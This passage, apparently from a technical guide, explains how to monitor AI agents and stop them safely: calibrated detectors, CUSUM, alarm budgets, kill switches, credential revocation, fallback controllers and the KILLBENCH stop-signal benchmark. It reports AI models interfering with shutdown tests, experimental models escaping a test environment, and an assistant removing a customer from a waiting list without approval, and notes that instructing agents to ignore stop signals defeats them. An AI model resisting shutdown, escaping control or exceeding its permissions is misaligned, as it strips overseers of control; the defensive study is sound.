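*StepShield* treats 8.1% as a realistic failure rate. That may be fair for ordinary mistakes, which agents make often, but successful attacks on a well-trained agent should be much rarer. A builder therefore needs a separate estimate of π for each kind of failure the detector is meant to catch.

### Checking every step

To stop a payment in time, a detector has to check each step, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step, the chance of at least one false alarm in a normal 50-step session is

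1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9%

That comes to about 490 false alarms a day. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 1% per session would require a rate of 0.02% per step. Keeping it at 0.045% per session would require 0.0009% per step, or one false alarm in about 111,000 steps.

This calculation assumes that false alarms occur independently. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) points out that in practice they tend to cluster in the same sessions, so the rate per step is a poor guide to how many sessions are affected. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the false-alarm rate over the whole run. The builder finds the most suspicious step in each normal run and sets the threshold so that only, say, 1% of these steps exceed it. About 1% of normal runs then raise a false alarm, however the alarms cluster, provided that the runs in use are about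 as long as the ones used to set the threshold.

### Calibrating on normal runs

A raw score has no natural meaning. A distance of 6.7 might be exceptional for one agent and routine for another. Conformal calibration converts the score into a p-value by comparing it with the scores of normal runs that the builder did not use to train the detector:

p = (number of normal runs scoring at least as high + 1) / (n + 1)

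Here n is the number of these calibration runs. If six of 999 normal sessions score at least as high as a new session, the new session's p-value is 7/1,000, or 0.7%. A detector that raises an alarm whenever p is 1% or less would flag it.

A normal session is guaranteed to have at most a 1% chance of a p-value that low, provided it comes from the same source as the calibration sessions. It is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, and only ten of those places lead to an alarm. This holds for any fixed scoring method, good or bad. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) develops the theory for detecting outliers, and *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) provides software for it.

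The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the false-alarm rate the bank wants determines how much data it needs. A rate of 0.045% requires at least 2,222 normal sessions. The bank's agent handles that many in a few hours, but a hospital agent that sees 20 patients a day would need almost four months. Naagarajan and Streif set their thresholds on only 21 successful runs, which can't support a false-alarm rate below 4.5% under the conformal formula.

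Even 2,222 sessions are barely enough, because the threshold is then the highest score among them, which depends a lot on chance. The guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, but the bank has only one. There is a 5% chance that the true false-alarm rate will exceed 0.135%, which would mean more than 13 false alarms a day instead of 4.5. Bates and colleagues also developed stricter p-values whose guarantee holds with high probability for the particular calibration set in use, but they miss more anomalies.

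The calibration sessions also have to be normal. If five sessions in 10,000 are compromised, a random sample of 2,222 will contain about one on average. If nobody notices the compromised session and it has the highest score, only sessions that score even higher will trigger an alarm. Someone should check the highest-scoring calibration sessions by hand, which takes little time because there are few of them.

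If the bank can wait until the end of the day, it can control precision directly. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the day's m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the first k sessions. Here q is the average share of alarms that the bank will accept being false. With q = 50%, m = 10,000 and nine alarms, the cut-off is 9 × 0.5/10,000, or 0.045%, the same figure as before. Instant payments need a version that decides on each case as it arrives, and Hennhöfer and colleagues note that such versions are more conservative.

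Calibration limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch anything. *PrefixGuard* (2026) calibrated 48 versions of a detector for agent runs to a false-alarm limit of 10%, and 25 of them never raised an alarm in testing. Those 25 sorted runs into only a few risk levels, and so many successful runs reached the highest level that raising an alarm even there would have exceeded the limit. On customer-service tasks, one version caught 84% of failures with 9% false alarms. Another version slightly exceeded the limit, with 11% false alarms.

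### When conditions change

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration runs and a new normal run could be shuffled together without changing the statistics. A new version of the agent or a change in what customers ask for breaks this assumption. If the bank calibrates in March and many customers pay tax bills in January, these large payments to an unfamiliar payee may look suspicious even though they are legitimate.

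In particle physics, for example, *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) describes an anomaly detector calibrated on collisions outside the range of masses being searched. Inside that range, its nominal 5% false-alarm rate was actually 8.7%. The researchers corrected this by giving more weight to the calibration events that most resembled the new ones. A bank could do the same if January brings more of a kind of payment it has already recorded, but not if the kind is entirely new, because its calibration data would contain no similar payments.

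Drift affects ranking as well as false alarms. When Naagarajan and Streif made an airline agent's choices more random but kept the old reference runs, AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793. It recovered to 0.814 after they recalibrated. The loss is small, but the false-alarm rate could change much more. They recommend calibrating each deployment separately and rechecking regularly.

The p-values can show when to recalibrate. Under unchanged conditions they spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a long run of small ones suggests that something has shifted. A statistical test can accumulate this evidence indefinitely while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%. However, *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) explains that if each new observation joins the reference data, the signal fades as the new conditions start to look normal. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) also shows that some drastic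 changes leave the p-values evenly spread, so the test can't detect them. A bank that has just changed its agent should recalibrate without waiting for the test to raise an alarm.

### Accumulating evidence

Some failures never produce one very unusual step. A hijacked agent might look up a few too many accounts, each lookup only slightly odd. The CUSUM statistic, short for cumulative sum, adds up this weak evidence:

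W(now) = max[ 0, W(before) + log( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ) ]

Here f₀(x) is the probability of the latest observation x if the agent is behaving normally, and f₁(x) is its probability if something has gone wrong. An observation twice as likely under failure as under normal behaviour adds log 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), to the sum, and one half as likely subtracts the same amount. The sum stays near zero during normal behaviour and climbs after a failure until it crosses the threshold. Dubey's prediction monitor in the previous section works similarly but adds up surprise, so it doesn't need f₁.

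A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small shift in the average of a noisy signal after 500 observations. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the shift 60 observations later. With a threshold of 1, it would have detected the shift sooner, but it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

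When false alarms are rare, the expected delay is approximately

delay ≈ log(1/α) / D

where α is the number of false alarms per step and D is the average evidence per step once the failure has begun. With one false alarm per 10,000 steps and 0.5 nats per step, the delay is 9.2/0.5, or about 18 steps. No other method can do much better on the standard worst-case measure of delay.

Allowing only one false alarm per 100,000 steps, instead of one per 10,000, would lengthen the delay by five steps, to 23. This is often worthwhile. The bank's 10,000 sessions contain about 500,000 steps a day, so the change would reduce false alarms from about 50 a day to about 5. Doubling the evidence per step, for example by watching a better signal, would halve the delay.

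An agent can do a lot in eighteen steps. If the bank agent needs four steps to read an invoice, add a payee, make a transfer and check the result, it can complete four thefts and start a fifth. A hospital agent could open several patients' records and draft an order in each. A taxi that makes ten decisions a second would travel 25 metres in eighteen steps at 50 km/h. If the failure begins at step 40 of a 50-step session, the session will probably end before the alarm.

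Real detectors may be slower still, because the formula assumes the builder knows both probabilities. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured how soon detectors noticed that a language model had started making things up. The theoretical minimum was about 1.3 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) at one false alarm per 100 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases they caught, which were less than a third of the total. Most of the gap arose because the detector's score captured only 0.78 of the 3.5 nats of information per token that Itkin estimated were available. The study covers one collection of texts, and an agent's steps contain more information than single tokens, so the ratio may not be the same for agents.

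CUSUM is therefore suited to slow failures. For a sudden one, such as an attempt to empty an account, the builder needs a second rule that judges each step on its own and runs before the action takes effect. Xie and colleagues note that a single-step rule gives the best chance of detecting a change the moment it happens. Running both rules adds their false alarms together, so each needs a stricter threshold than it would alone.

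A single threshold may also not suit all conditions. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives CUSUM a separate threshold for each driving mode. Detection was faster than with a single threshold, at the same or a lower false-alarm rate. A bank could likewise set separate thresholds for household bills and business payments, though it would then need calibration data for each.

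### Alarm fatigue

An alarm is useful only if someone acts on it. People who receive mostly false alarms tend to answer more slowly, check less carefully or stop looking. Hospitals and banks call this alarm fatigue or alert fatigue, and it can cause people to catch fewer real problems with a more sensitive detector.

At five minutes per alarm, the 104 alarms in the first example would take one person almost nine hours to examine, and the 490 from step-by-step checking would take 41 hours. If overloaded staff properly examine only a quarter of the 104 alarms, they catch about one of the five compromised sessions. A stricter detector that found only 60% of the compromised sessions, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would produce 13 alarms a day. If the staff examined all 13, they would catch three compromised sessions.

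Naagarajan and Streif recommend setting the threshold according to how many alarms the staff can handle, and using the detector to rank runs for review. They also warn that someone could use the detector to quietly drop failed runs, so the record of alarms should be open to audit.

Ranking works well when the amount of human review is fixed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), also by Advani, examined runs in which an agent claimed success although it had failed. For the same amount of review, simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many of these runs as the best language-model judge. The classifiers had learned from labelled examples of the same kinds of task, so a new deployment would need its own labels.

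An alarm budget based on an average day can still fail, because alarms arrive together when conditions change, as the Waymo cars' requests for confirmation did during the San Francisco power cuts. The builder should also decide what happens when nobody answers an alarm.

### Weighing the costs

The budget sets an upper limit on alarms, but it doesn't show whether a particular alarm is worth raising. That depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that a session is compromised given its score, M the cost of missing a compromised session, and F the cost of stopping a normal one. Letting the session continue costs pM on average and stopping it costs (1 − p)F. Stopping is cheaper when

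p > F / (F + M)

If a missed theft costs the bank £1,200 and a false stop costs £20 in staff time and late fees, stopping a payment saves money on average whenever the probability of theft, p, exceeds 1.6%. Alarms from the detector in the first example meet this condition, because 4% of them are real. A detector with low precision can therefore still be useful, unless false stops are expensive or staff start ignoring its alarms.

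Scores are rarely accurate probabilities, so comparing thresholds is easier in practice. The builder keeps lowering the threshold as long as each additional failure caught brings fewer than M/F additional false alarms, which is 60 for the bank. When Naagarajan and Streif raised their detector's false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%, its detection rate rose from 57.6% to 63.2%. In 10,000 runs of which 1% fail, that change would catch 5.6 more failures and raise 495 more false alarms, or 88 per additional failure caught. This is more than 60, so the bank should keep the higher threshold. If 5% of runs fail, the change would add only 17 false alarms per additional failure caught, so the bank should lower the threshold.

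Human review is a third option. Suppose a review costs R = £4 and always reaches the right answer. Review is cheaper than letting the session continue when pM is more than R, which means p is above R/M, or 0.33%. It is cheaper than stopping the session when (1 − p)F is more than R, which means p is below 1 − R/F, or 80%. If tired reviewers catch only a quarter of the thefts they see, the lower limit rises to 1.3%, because each review prevents less loss.

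By the same rule, the hospital should set a separate threshold for each kind of action. If a wrong potassium order does a hundred times as much harm as a wrong antibiotic order, and a pharmacist takes equally long to check either, the potassium order should be reviewed at a hundredth of the probability of error that would trigger review of the antibiotic order.

### Graded responses

With only one response, a single threshold has to serve both for mild suspicion and for near certainty. A graded response attaches a separate threshold to each action, so that mild suspicion leads to something cheap. For the bank, the costs above suggest the following:

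| Response | When to use it | Cost if the session is normal |
|---|---|---|
| Log | p below 0.33% | Storage |
| Slow down | An alarm from the first detector, before anyone has reviewed it | A few seconds while a second detector checks |
| Ask | p from 0.33% to 80% after the second check | £4 and a short delay |
| Stop | p above 80% | £20 |

A slower second check can remove most of the false alarms before they reach a person. Suppose the bank holds the 104 flagged sessions for a few seconds and sends them to a judge as accurate as the one in *StepShield*. The judge confirms 4.3 of the 4.5 real alarms and 5.6 of the 100 false ones. Staff then receive about ten alarms a day, of which 43% are real, close to the target of half. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. The judge is probably more likely to flag a normal session if the first detector flagged it, so the true percentage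 would be lower.

Halting an agent requires a much stricter threshold than sending its calls for review, and strict thresholds miss many cases. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* tests a probe that reads an agent's internal activations to predict whether it is about to leak information. At a threshold strict enough for halting the agent, the probe caught only 26% of leaking episodes by the first leak. It caught far more at a looser threshold suited to sending single calls for review. A halting threshold set on the probe's training episodes didn't carry over to new ones, so the threshold has to be set on separate data. The researchers also considered halting the agent only when a second detector agrees.

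The taxi has fewer options because nobody can review a decision within a second. Instead of asking a person, it can slow down when the evidence is weak and stop only if the evidence gets stronger. Slowing down barely inconveniences a passenger if the alarm is false, and it gives the detector more observations per metre travelled. At a flooded road, the detector has to get the stronger evidence before the car reaches the water.

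## Stopping an agent safely

An alarm prevents harm only if something then stops the agent without causing other harm. The simplest mechanism is a kill switch, which shuts the agent down. It prevents the agent from taking further actions but has no effect on processes the agent has already started.

### Why ending the process may not end the harm

Suppose the bank agent has sent 40 wrong transfers when an employee ends its process. On an instant-payment network, most of the money has already reached the thief's bank. A few transfers may still be in a queue, and a different program will send them on schedule. The agent may also have written a script that makes further transfers, or scheduled a task for midnight, and the operating system can run both after the agent's process ends.

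The hospital agent can harm a patient by stopping between two steps. To change a patient's blood thinner, it cancels the old order and then drafts the new one. If it stops after the cancellation, the patient has no order for either drug, and she may miss several doses before anyone notices. If a taxi's driving software shuts down at 50 km/h, the taxi keeps moving. If the taxi brakes to a halt in a traffic lane, the driver behind may hit it.

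Even an agent that is working normally can't undo some of its actions. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, describes a case from August 2026 in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it could not reverse the removal.

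### The procedure in order

The trigger for stopping an agent should be somewhere the agent can't reach, on a separate machine or under a separate account, with credentials the agent never holds. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommended this arrangement when it applied its guidance to OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. In some tests, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the trigger should not depend on the agent's cooperation.

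A timer is one useful trigger. The monitor renews the agent's permission to act every few seconds, and the agent loses that permission if no renewal arrives. The agent therefore stops if the monitor crashes, whereas with an ordinary switch it would keep running unwatched. The disadvantage is that every fault in the monitor interrupts a healthy agent, so the stop has to be safe enough to happen often.

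A person also needs the authority to use the trigger. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026. The advice asks organisations to name who is responsible for an agent's operations and to make sure they can halt it immediately, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx adds that someone must be able to do so "without a meeting".

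The second step is to cut the agent's access, beginning with the connection that can do the most damage, which for the bank agent is the payment interface. Once the interface rejects the agent's credentials, any leftover script that relies on them is blocked too. The NCSC advises cutting the agent's network access and its connection to the model that runs it. It also recommends a separate identity for each agent, because blocking an agent that shares a colleague's account would lock the colleague out too.

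Revoking a credential doesn't always take effect at once, because many systems accept a credential until it expires without checking whether it has been revoked. If the bank's credentials last 15 minutes, a thief's script could keep using one for up to 15 minutes after the bank revokes it. The NCSC recommends short-lived credentials, which limit this delay. Staff also need to look for credentials the agent created for itself, since those may still work after the original is revoked.

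Third, someone has to deal with the actions the agent left unfinished. A transfer that has not left the bank can be deleted. If it has left but isn't final, the bank can try to cancel it, and if it is final, the bank can only ask for the money back. If the connection failed before the confirmation arrived, staff may not know whether the transfer went through. Sending the payment again might pay the builder twice, while dropping it might leave him unpaid. Designers avoid this by giving every action a unique reference number. Staff can then look up that number in the receiving system, which ignores a second request with the same number.

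Reversal normally runs from the latest action to the earliest, because later ones may depend on earlier ones. Google Cloud recommends "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that staff can reverse each group as a unit. The hospital should group the cancellation of the old blood thinner with the order for the new one, so that a stop leaves the patient with one drug or the other. Reversal isn't always safer. If the patient has already taken the first dose of the new drug, a pharmacist may do better to complete the change than to restore the old order.

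A person or a simple program should do this work instead of the suspect agent, using a record that the agent could not alter. Nobody should rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

The fourth step is to hand over the agent's work. Whoever takes over needs enough time, enough staff and a list of what the agent has finished, what is pending and what can't wait. If a bank stops an agent that screens payments for fraud, the payments go unscreened unless the bank has kept another way to screen them.

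The last step is to restart the agent. The criteria for restarting should exist before the incident, because staff will be under pressure to restart early while the service is down. For the bank agent, reasonable criteria are that staff know the cause, every pending transfer has a final status, the agent has new credentials, and the corrected version behaves properly when staff replay the failed run. The bank could then restart the agent with low payment limits and raise them over several days.

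US banks have been putting parts of this procedure in place since July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Banking and industry sources told Hindustan Times that several large and mid-sized banks have restricted their agents' credentials and made passwords and activity records inaccessible to the agents. Some limit how long an agent can run and how much it can do. The banks are also reviewing kill switches that would disconnect an agent from other systems and identify any processes it had created. For the handover, they are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. The sources are unnamed, and only one person described several of these measures, so it is unclear how many banks have adopted each.

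### How much gets through before the stop

The damage an agent can do before a stop takes effect is at most

exposure = actions per second × (detection time + revocation time) × largest loss per action

Suppose a payment agent makes two transfers a second, each for up to €500. The detector takes 30 seconds to raise the alarm, and revoking the agent's access takes another 20. In those 50 seconds the agent makes 100 transfers, worth up to €50,000 in total.

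Limiting the agent to one transfer every 10 seconds reduces the loss to five transfers, or €2,500. A detector twice as fast would save much less, because 35 seconds at the original rate still allows 70 transfers worth €35,000. A rate limit also takes effect before anyone knows something is wrong, and works equally well against theft and error.

The calculation changes if the detector needs a certain number of observations instead of a certain amount of time. The cumulative detector in the previous section needed about 18 steps. If each step is a transfer, the agent makes 18 transfers before the alarm, however fast it works. At two transfers a second, it makes another 40 during revocation, for a total of 58, or €29,000. At one every 10 seconds, it makes only two more, for a total of 20, or €10,000. In this case, the rate limit reduces only the losses during revocation. To reduce the losses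 before the alarm, the bank needs a detector that needs fewer observations, a lower limit per transfer or a cap on the total.

The most direct control is a cap on the total an agent can send. If the agent needs human approval to send more than €2,000 a day, the exposure is €2,000 a day however slow the detector is. The bank must also cap the total across all its agents, because one flaw can affect many of them. If 1,000 customers' agents each lose €2,000, the bank's exposure is €2 million.

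Such limits slow legitimate work. Paying 400 salaries takes 200 seconds at two transfers a second and more than an hour at one every 10 seconds. The bank could exempt a list of payments that a person has approved in advance, provided the agent can't edit the list afterwards.

### Choosing a way to stop

A kill switch is one of several designs, and most agents need a combination.

| Design | What it does | What remains afterwards | Suitable use |
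|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | Ends the agent's processes | Pending actions and half-finished work | An agent that only searches or reads |
| Slowing or pausing | Reduces the rate of actions, to zero if necessary | A loaded agent, possibly compromised, with its work intact | An alarm that staff have not yet reviewed |
| Revoking credentials | Makes other systems refuse the agent's requests | A running agent that can't act through those systems | The bank agent |
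| Fallback controller | Hands control to a simple program that engineers have verified | A reduced service | An insulin pump or an aircraft |
| Minimal-risk manoeuvre | Brings a vehicle to a stop in the least dangerous place it can reach | A stationary vehicle | The taxi |

Pausing is the least disruptive response to a false alarm, because the agent can resume where it stopped. But its information may be out of date by then. For example, if staff release a medication order after a three-hour pause, the patient's laboratory results may have changed, so the agent should check them again before it continues.

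### The Simplex architecture

When a system can't simply stop, something else has to control it. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes a general solution called the Simplex architecture. It has an advanced controller that performs well but is too complicated to verify, a baseline controller that performs less well but is simple enough to verify, and a decision module that switches between them. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its main flight controller is new and sophisticated, and its secondary controller uses the older, well-understood control laws of the Boeing 747.

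The decision module must switch while the baseline controller can still prevent harm. Let R be the recoverable region, the set of states from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If the module checks the system every Δ seconds, the switching condition is:

- If every state the system could reach in the next Δ seconds under the advanced controller lies in R, leave that controller in charge.
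- Otherwise, switch to the baseline controller now.

A system that starts in R therefore stays in R. Either the advanced controller can't move the system out of R before the next check, or the baseline controller takes over while the system is still inside. This holds regardless of the quality of the advanced controller, which could be a neural network that nobody understands.

For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards an obstacle needs 20²/(2 × 4), or 50 metres, to stop if the baseline controller brakes at 4 m/s². The advanced controller might accelerate at up to 2 m/s² before the next check. If the module checks every 0.1 seconds, the car could travel another 2 metres and reach 20.2 m/s, from which it needs 51 metres to stop. The module must therefore switch to the baseline controller when the obstacle is 53 metres away. If it checks only once a second, it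 must switch at 81.5 metres, so more frequent checks let the advanced controller keep control for longer.

The guarantee holds only if the assumptions used to calculate R are true. If the road is so wet that the car can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 100 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A module that assumes a dry road would switch at 53 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle. The designer can assume the lowest plausible friction instead, but the baseline controller will then take over more often.

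Engineers call this wider family of designs run-time assurance. It suits physical systems because engineers can calculate R from equations of motion. A software agent has no such equations, but some of its risks are simple enough to define R without them. For the bank agent, R could be all states in which unapproved, irreversible payments total no more than €2,000. The decision module adds each proposed payment to the running total, and if the sum exceeds the limit, the baseline controller holds the payment. A programmer can verify this rule because it involves only addition and comparison.

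Many software agents have no obvious baseline controller. For example, no simple program can safely take over a half-finished email negotiation, and repeating the last message might make matters worse. It is easier to find a fallback for routine work. If a customer pays the same bills every month, a bank could fall back on standing orders, and it might not need an agent for these payments at all. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with US and other agencies, advises organisations to consider lower-risk alternatives for repetitive tasks.

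### A medical fallback

Automated insulin pumps use a similar idea. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and need a continuous supply. In its automatic mode, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G pump adjusts the dose every few minutes using readings from a glucose sensor. If the readings stop, the pump switches to a fixed rate for up to 90 minutes. If the readings haven't returned by then, it leaves automatic mode and returns to the rates the patient and her doctor programmed beforehand.

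Switching the pump off would be more dangerous, because a patient with no insulin can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood, within hours. But the preset rate isn't always safe, because if the patient's glucose was falling when the sensor failed, even the usual rate could push it too low. The insulin already under her skin also keeps working for several hours, and the pump can't remove it. The fallback therefore depends on the patient noticing the alert and testing her blood, so it involves a handover to her as well as a change of controller.

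### Bringing a car to a stop

SAE International, which sets standards for the car industry, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A minimal risk manoeuvre is the sequence of actions that gets the vehicle there. UN Regulation 157 specifies one for cars that steer and brake themselves on motorways. The car alerts the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond within about 10 seconds, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². At that rate, stopping takes about 4 seconds and 35 metres from 60 km/h, or 9 seconds and 163 metres from 130 km/h.

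A driverless taxi has no driver to choose where to stop, so its software has to. The car can stop in its lane, pull over to the kerb, or drive on to a car park or side street. Pulling over or driving on usually leaves it in a better place, but requires more driving by a system that has just detected a reason to stop. A car with a faulty door sensor can safely drive to a car park, but one that can't detect what is around it should move as little as possible.

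In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, then a General Motors company. The taxi braked but ran her over before stopping. According to Cruise's recall filing, its software then wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The prescribed response to a side collision was to pull over rather than stay stopped, so the taxi drove on about 20 feet (6 metres) with the woman underneath it.

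Pulling over caused further injury in this case, although it is a sensible response to many minor collisions because it clears the lane. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that one camera had a view of the woman's legs throughout, but the software had not identified them as part of a person. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change their software so they would stay put after similar collisions. The lesson for designers is to test the fallback with the same faulty perception that might trigger it.

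### When a stop needs more people than there are

Waymo's cars had the opposite problem during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when they stood still for too long. Some waited at dead traffic signals because staff could not keep up with the cars' requests for confirmation. Waymo said its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as an extra precaution in the early days of the service, and they worked while they were rare.

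In an invented example, 20 employees each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 100 requests arrive each minute, 600 are waiting after ten minutes, and a car that joins the queue then waits 15 minutes. A designer who uses "stop and ask" as the safe state should calculate how long the queue would get if an event affected the whole fleet, and decide what a car does if no answer comes.

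Waymo eventually suspended the service, instructed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in groups. It also announced a software update that would give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark signals with fewer requests to staff. The update reduces the demand for staff during a power cut, but another event could still cause the whole fleet to request help at once.

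### When nobody can find the switch

Knight Capital is the standard example of a trading firm whose software caused large losses within minutes. On 1 August 2012, its automated routing system was supposed to process 212 small customer orders. Instead, it sent millions of orders over 45 minutes and made over four million trades in 154 stocks, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement, *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

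The order traces the fault to an update that a technician had installed on only seven of the eight servers. The eighth still contained old code, which the new orders activated by accident. That code could no longer tell when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. Before the market opened, the system had sent 97 automatic emails mentioning the error. Knight had not designed these as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

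Knight had no procedure for disconnecting the system from the market once trading began, so staff tried to repair it while it was running. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the old code active on those as well and increased the losses. They should have cut the system's access to the market first, although restoring an earlier version is often the right repair. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any automatic control, so trading continued after the account exceeded it.

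### When the threshold itself causes harm

China's stock exchanges introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index of large companies paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market reached both thresholds on the rule's first day and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening, after about 15 minutes of trading. The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule from 8 January.

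The regulator said that the circuit breaker was not the main cause of the falls but had a "magnet effect". As prices neared the threshold, investors rushed to sell while they still could, which pushed prices down further. The two thresholds were also close together, so after the first pause a fall of only two more percentage points would close the market. US exchanges pause trading at falls of 7% and 13% and close for the day only at 20%.

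Two trading days are too few to tell how much of the selling the rule caused, because prices had also fallen sharply the previous summer without it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), a theoretical study in the *Journal of Finance*, shows that a magnet effect can arise among fully rational investors. The same could happen among AI agents that trade or move money for different owners. If the agents can predict when a bank will freeze transfers, each has a reason to send its payments sooner. A bank could reduce this incentive by slowing transfers gradually as the total rises, instead of freezing them all at one published figure.

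### Stopping someone else's agent

In the cases so far, whoever wanted to stop the agent also controlled its machine or its credentials. A website operator controls neither when a stranger's agent visits. The operator can try to recognise and block the agent, as US banks do to keep outside agents from operating in customers' accounts. The operator could also place text on the site's pages that leads the agent to stop. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduced KILLBENCH, a benchmark that tests this second approach.

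The researchers gave agents 550 harmful requests on seven simulated websites, covering eight kinds of harm, such as collecting personal data and harassment. The second page each agent visited contained one of four types of stop signal: a handwritten command, a legal warning, a string of characters optimised against another model, or AutoGuard, a text the researchers selected through automated search. They counted a stop as a success if the agent halted as soon as it met the signal, before taking any harmful action. The first column of results below leaves out runs in which the agent refused before seeing the signal. The second column comes from 250 ordinary tasks the researchers gave to GPT-5.2.

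| Stop signal | Harmful runs halted, average over all agents | Ordinary tasks completed, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

AutoGuard stopped slightly fewer than half of the harmful runs, but also most of the legitimate work. The handwritten command stopped about as many harmful runs but let agents complete almost no legitimate tasks. The optimised string disrupted legitimate work less, mainly because few agents responded to it.

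AutoGuard's success rate varied widely between agents. It halted 98% of harmful runs with Grok-4.3 working from screenshots as well as text. When operators had instructed their agents in advance to ignore stop signals, the average fell to 16%. An attacker can easily add such an instruction, so the lower figure is the better guide to how AutoGuard would perform against a determined attacker. On a model with its safety training removed, AutoGuard still halted 39% of runs, while the legal warning halted almost none.

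Even these figures overstate how often agents would halt on real websites, because the benchmark ensured that agents reached the page with the signal. An agent might otherwise never open that page, or might discard the text before processing it. The researchers also ran each combination only once, and measured whether the agent halted but did not check whether the harmful task would have succeeded.

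Adversarial training may also make agents harder for websites to stop. Methods such as SecPO train agents to ignore instructions embedded in data, and a stop signal on a web page is such an instruction. Lee and colleagues suggest placing signals only on sensitive pages, such as payment forms, and eventually replacing them with an authenticated channel through which a site could specify what agents may do. Until such a channel exists, refusing a transfer is safer for a bank than relying on a stop signal to prevent it.

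### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act contains the most general duty to provide a stop. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. A button that only shut down the taxi's driving software while the taxi was moving at speed would not meet this requirement. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as a way to achieve this.

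Both articles apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and the EU has postponed the duties they impose. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. For example, the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not paying their bills. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without human involvement.

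Rules for trading are older and more specific. The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear erroneous, before they reach the market. Knight paid $12 million to settle charges in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale draws several measures from the case, including controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. EU rules on algorithmic trading require a "kill functionality" that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. This deals directly with pending actions, which ending the trading program would not do. Both sets of rules cover an AI agent that trades shares but not one that pays household bills.

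Countries that apply UN Regulation 157 approve a car with automated lane-keeping only if it can perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre. A separate EU regulation also requires this of fully driverless vehicles. The United States doesn't apply the UN regulation, and its federal regulator has dealt with unsafe stops largely through recalls such as Cruise's.

US medical-device rules require insulin pumps that accept commands from a separate automated controller to keep treatment safe both when communication with the controller fails and when it returns. A controller that reconnects without a record of what the pump delivered in the meantime could order the same insulin twice. The hospital agent poses the same risk after a restart, but whether medical-device law applies to it depends on its intended use and on how much it leaves to the clinician.

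## Choosing between robustness and flexibility

Even a perfectly safe stop leaves the customer's bill unpaid, so a safeguard that blocks or stops an agent always reduces its flexibility to some degree. A developer needs to know how much of that loss is unavoidable and how much comes from the method. Researchers first studied this in image classifiers, where they could ask precisely whether making a classifier withstand attacks makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

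### A task where nobody can have both

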